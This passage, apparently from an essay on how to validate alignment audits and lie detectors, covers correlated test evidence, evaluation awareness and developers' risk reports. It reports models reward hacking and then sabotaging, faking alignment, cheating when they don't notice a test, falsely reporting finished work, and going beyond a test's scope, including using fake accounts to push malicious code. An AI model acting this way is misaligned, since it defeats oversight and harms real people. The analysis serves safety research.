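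Calculator hacking is also a fault that arose naturally, first appearing in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on a simulation of that model's release and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour. This test avoids one weakness of model organisms, since nobody had deliberately trained the model to behave this way. However, it covers only one fairly common and mild fault, which the researchers already knew about.

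*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a more serious case, produced at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training process. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' goals, which they had not trained it to do.

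A model like this is a less artificial test for an audit. The researchers had no sabotage examples for the model to imitate, so an auditor couldn't succeed just by getting it to repeat them. After chat-based safety training, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so an audit limited to chats would probably have missed the problem. The case is still partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks could work.

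More realistic tests also have less complete answer keys. An experimenter who trains a model to flatter users knows what an audit should find, but when a fault arises on its own, researchers know only what they have seen the model do. If an auditor reports a hidden goal that nobody suspected, the researchers may be unable to tell whether it is a discovery or a false alarm.

### Answers that a computer can check

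In mathematics, researchers can know the answer to a question that most experts couldn't settle, because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step of a formal proof. This helps with a limitation of the easy-to-hard experiments, which used hard questions that people had already answered.

Researchers could use machine-checked results as the answer key in a sandwiching experiment. They would collect mathematical claims that a computer had confirmed or refuted, and hide the verdicts from the supervisors. The supervisors would read a model's arguments in ordinary language and decide whether each claim was true. Experts would not need to mark the answers, as long as the claims were settled after the model's training data ended.

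The most useful claims would be those that mathematicians had guessed wrong. In the eighteenth century, Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. Nearly 200 years later, in 1966, a computer search found that

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5.$$

Enough recent examples of this kind could help researchers distinguish methods that report expert opinion from those that report a model's own conclusions, at least in mathematics.

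A proof assistant guarantees only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended claim. Failing to find a proof is not evidence that a claim is false, so the answer key can include only claims that have been proved or disproved.

A more important limitation is that these tasks are precisely defined. Nobody has a formal version of the claim that a training plan is safe or that a model has no hidden goals, so success with proofs would be better evidence about supervising code or calculations than about judging a model's intentions.

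### The failures that nobody noticed

A natural failure can become a test case only if someone notices it. Medicine has a similar problem. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that doctors usually do a confirmatory procedure only on people with at least one positive result, so they don't learn how many sick people had only negative results.

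Suppose a company's models fail seriously 100 times. In 80 cases the failure is clumsy, and in 20 it is subtle. The staff notice 70 of the clumsy failures and 2 of the subtle ones, and use those 72 to test a new detector. The detector catches 90% of clumsy failures and 10% of subtle ones, whether or not the staff noticed them:

| Failures | Clumsy | Subtle | Share the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
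| Noticed by staff | 70 | 2 | 88% |
| Not noticed | 10 | 18 | 39% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 74% |

The company would measure 88%, although it wants the detector mainly for the failures its staff miss.

Comparing two ways of finding failures can help estimate how many both missed. Suppose users report 60 failures, an automated monitor finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the failures that users reported. If it also found half of the rest, its 50 failures are half of the total, which must be 100. The two lists contain 80 different failures, so users and the monitor both missed an estimated 20. Like other estimates from agreement, this one assumes that the two methods find failures independently. If there were 40 more failures of a kind that neither users nor the monitor could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

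Developers can also examine a random sample of conversations that nobody has flagged. If they check 100,000 and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.003%. But this estimate covers only failures that the human or model checkers would recognise. A type of deception that they mistake for normal behaviour could appear in the sample hundreds of times without changing the result.

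## How much should several passed tests raise our confidence?

Each kind of test leaves some doubt about whether a tool will work where nobody can check it, so a developer can run several. A lie detector that has passed three tests looks more trustworthy than one that has passed a single test. How much more depends on how easily a detector that doesn't work could have passed all three.

### What one pass is worth

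Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new lie detector works in the target setting. The detector then passes a test. A detector that works in the target setting would pass this test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass it 60% of the time, perhaps because the lies in the test are clumsy. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{doesn't}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{doesn't})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{doesn't})}.$$

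If a detector has a 30% chance of working before a test, the odds that it works are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If working detectors pass 90% of the time and detectors that don't work pass 60% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. That gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of about 39%. If detectors that don't work also passed 90% of the time, a pass would leave the probability at 30%.

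A failure would change our confidence more than a pass. Since 10% of the detectors that work fail the test, compared with 40% of those that don't, a failure would lower the probability that the detector works from 30% to about 10%. Easy tests often tell us more when a detector fails them than when it passes. Leike makes a similar point about alignment in an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*: serious trouble with today's models would be a reason to worry about future ones, but success today doesn't rule out failure later.

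The 60% is the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody has a collection of detectors known to fail in the target setting. Researchers can estimate it roughly by testing deliberately defective tools, as Korznikov and colleagues did with partly random autoencoders, but this covers only the defects somebody thought of.

### Why ten passes can be worth little more than one

If three tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, and three passes raise the probability to about 59%. The tests are independent if, among detectors that don't work in the target setting, those that pass one test are no more likely than the others to pass the next. This is hard to believe when every test rests on the same transfer assumption. Suppose the models in all the tests lie in an unnatural style because researchers trained them on synthetic text. A detector that responds to that style can pass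 every test and still miss real lies.

The table shows the developer's confidence after one, three and ten passes. Detectors that work always have a 90% chance of passing each test.

| How detectors that don't work behave | 1 pass | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have an independent 60% chance on each test | 39% | 59% | 96% |
| Half respond to the style and pass 90% of the time; the rest pass 30% | 39% | 45% | 46% |
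| Two thirds respond to the style and pass 90% of the time; the rest never pass | 39% | 39% | 39% |

In every row, a detector that doesn't work has a 60% chance of passing any one test, so a developer who studied each test separately couldn't tell which row applied. In the second row, the first few passes rule out most of the non-working detectors that don't respond to the style. Further passes barely raise our confidence, because a detector that responds to the style passes as often as one that works.

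Many benchmarks can have the same gap. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven benchmarks and finds that none scores whether a model's answer helps the user check it. It also points out that behaviour in real use depends on the software around the model. Two medical services could use the same model, but one could answer questions immediately while the other first asks about medications and allergies. Tests of the model alone can't distinguish the two services, however many we run.

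Several passes can also share a cause if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if the effect is general, a model could pass every test it recognises and behave worse elsewhere.

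Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its own audits. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to discount the audit.

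### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to a developer's whole case for releasing a model. They imagine AI agents doing most of the research needed to show that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming. They argue that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

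One of the two main parts of their argument is that it is hard to judge how much proxies, such as honesty tests and model organisms, reveal about a powerful model. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten faults in small models, had benchmarks for common failures, but they also call measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Combining several results can make us far too confident, even if each is correct within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. If all ten assume the same theory of how models acquire their characters, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

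Papers can share errors because they have the same AI author, use the same methods, or had human reviewers with the same biases. Some of these links are easy to find, but Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins and sets a third to heads only when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, yet together they determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become doubtful at once.

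### Why AI-written research may be harder to trust

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when AI agents do the work. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the tested model that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Agents can also produce more papers than anyone has time to review, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

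Current models do misrepresent their work. According to developers' 2026 figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that the agents can be unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers will miss future errors, because the developers caught this behaviour.

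People could reasonably trust AI-written research less, and the main harm might then be wasted effort, because thousands of papers would change very few minds. But they would need to discount the whole collection for what the papers have in common, as well as discounting each paper separately. If each paper multiplied the odds of safety by only 1.1, treating 100 papers as independent would multiply those odds by nearly 14,000.

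Bowkis and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with probabilities that records which uncertainties depend on which others.
- Have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies that people can check. A second agent tests the replacement by using it to predict the original conclusions.
- Have one team hide errors in a collection of papers, and measure how many another team finds with AI assistance.
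- Test agents on predicting sets of correlated events with known outcomes.

The belief network helps only with links that somebody has noticed. The few new studies would be easier to review, but they could score well by repeating the original mistakes. When researchers hide errors on purpose, they know what reviewers should find, so they can measure how often reviewers miss a mistake, provided that the hidden errors resemble the ones agents make on their own.

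Methods such as debate don't yet solve the problem. They can divide a hard question into easier ones, but one of those may be how much we can learn about the next model from an experiment on a particular model organism, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

### How a developer combines its evidence

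Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real example of such a combination, in considering whether the company's most capable models might have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour.

| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about unnoticed misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
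| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, which includes audits | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report, points out that many of the report's conclusions depend on an earlier claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Without that claim, a clean audit and the absence of visible misalignment in earlier models would both be much weaker evidence. The essay finds the experimental evidence weak but accepts the four lines of evidence taken together.

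Whether that is justified depends on how much the four lines of evidence overlap. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment was 20% beforehand, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to come from a sound model as from a misaligned one. If the four are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. Now suppose that one misaligned model in ten could appear sound on all four, while each line of evidence is as strong as before by itself. The chance is then 2.5%, about eight times as high, and almost all of that comes from models that can hide their misalignment. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic does list among the limitations of its argument the possibility that the model has stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than Anthropic believes.

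Anthropic has also tried to defend its audits without relying on their results. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers attempts to defeat training monitors and the risk that training had made the model good at the tests themselves. The test with three overt saboteurs is part of the same effort. An argument based on a model's limited ability stops holding as models improve, so Anthropic has to make it again for each stronger model.

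Safety assessments sometimes rely on earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document reporting its test results at release), Anthropic notes that it had judged the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 to be very low. It concludes that the risk of Opus 5 is also very low, because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. Reusing the earlier assessment saves work, but any mistake in it carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.

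Outside reviewers can catch some mistakes. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and other materials. It judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find a bad inference but not a failure the company overlooked when collecting the evidence.

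### Can developers learn from their mistakes?

Later experiments helped physicists correct their mistake about the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the same institute, compares alignment with training an AI system to make money. Developers could start with simulated trades, move on to real ones and then let the system run a company. Each step would give them more direct feedback at a greater but still tolerable risk. In alignment, the equivalent last step would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the resulting catastrophe.

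Developers get some direct feedback from current models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute had connected its tests deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In September, Anthropic cited these incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. So an assessment can be too optimistic, and developers can correct it without a catastrophe.

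Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January that nobody identified until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude may also overlook the kinds of misbehaviour that Claude models are prone to.

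The company's earlier tests had already found the underlying faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It says previous system cards had described both tendencies. The company had underestimated their importance, which supports the claim by Bowkis and colleagues that judging relevance is a large part of the problem.

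People can also disagree about what to learn from a mistake. During the institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they noticed the test. Better training would probably improve behavior in real use too, but noticing the test would not.

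The argument in the note on feedback depends on how similar successive models are. One reader replied that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, so lessons from one model should be useful for the next. This is a fair point about general ability, but particular behaviours can change abruptly. In peralice's experiment, the sentence about a benchmark lowered cheating by 4 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and by 27 points for Fable 5.2.

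The argument that alignment has no safe feedback is too strong for today's models, but it is much more convincing for the first model that can both hide its intentions and do irreversible harm. Developers can learn from smaller mistakes before that model exists, as long as they find them quickly and future models fail in similar ways.

### Choosing tests that fail for different reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to be more optimistic about evaluating the research itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. When scientists doubt a method, they often try another with different weaknesses.

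The second row of the earlier table shows how much this can help. Half of the detectors that don't work respond to the unnatural style of the test lies. Suppose the second test uses lies that a model told during ordinary training, which lack that style. Every detector that doesn't work then has only a 30% chance of passing it. Passing both tests raises the developer's confidence to 66%, whereas ten passes on the original kind of test raise it to only 46%.

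To choose two tests that don't share a weakness, researchers need to work out how a bad tool might pass the first, then find a second that it can't pass in the same way. For a white-box tool, they could combine model organisms made with several training methods, a fault that arose naturally, and a bluffing game whose rules determine the correct answers. Separate teams should build the cases, since one team may repeat a mistake without noticing. Researchers can then run deliberately defective tools through all the tests. If the same defective tools keep passing, the tests share more weaknesses than they appear to.

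Even so, tests with different weaknesses may also share one. All the cases in the example involve models that researchers can study today, so none can rule out a failure that appears only in much more capable models.

Registering predictions in advance guards against selective reporting, another reason bad tools pass. Suppose researchers try three versions of the original test and report only that the detector passed one. A detector that works would pass at least one of three independent tests 99.9% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 94% of the time. The reported pass should therefore raise the developer's confidence from 30% to only 31%. If the researchers name the test and the passing score beforehand and publish the result either way, a pass should raise it to 39%.

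The same applies to a company's account of its own failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring because the mistakes it disclosed were no worse than expected, but only on the presumption that the company hadn't left out the worst ones. A commitment to publish every result would make that presumption easier to check. It wouldn't remove a flaw that all the tests share, because a detector that responds to an unnatural style would still pass a registered test.
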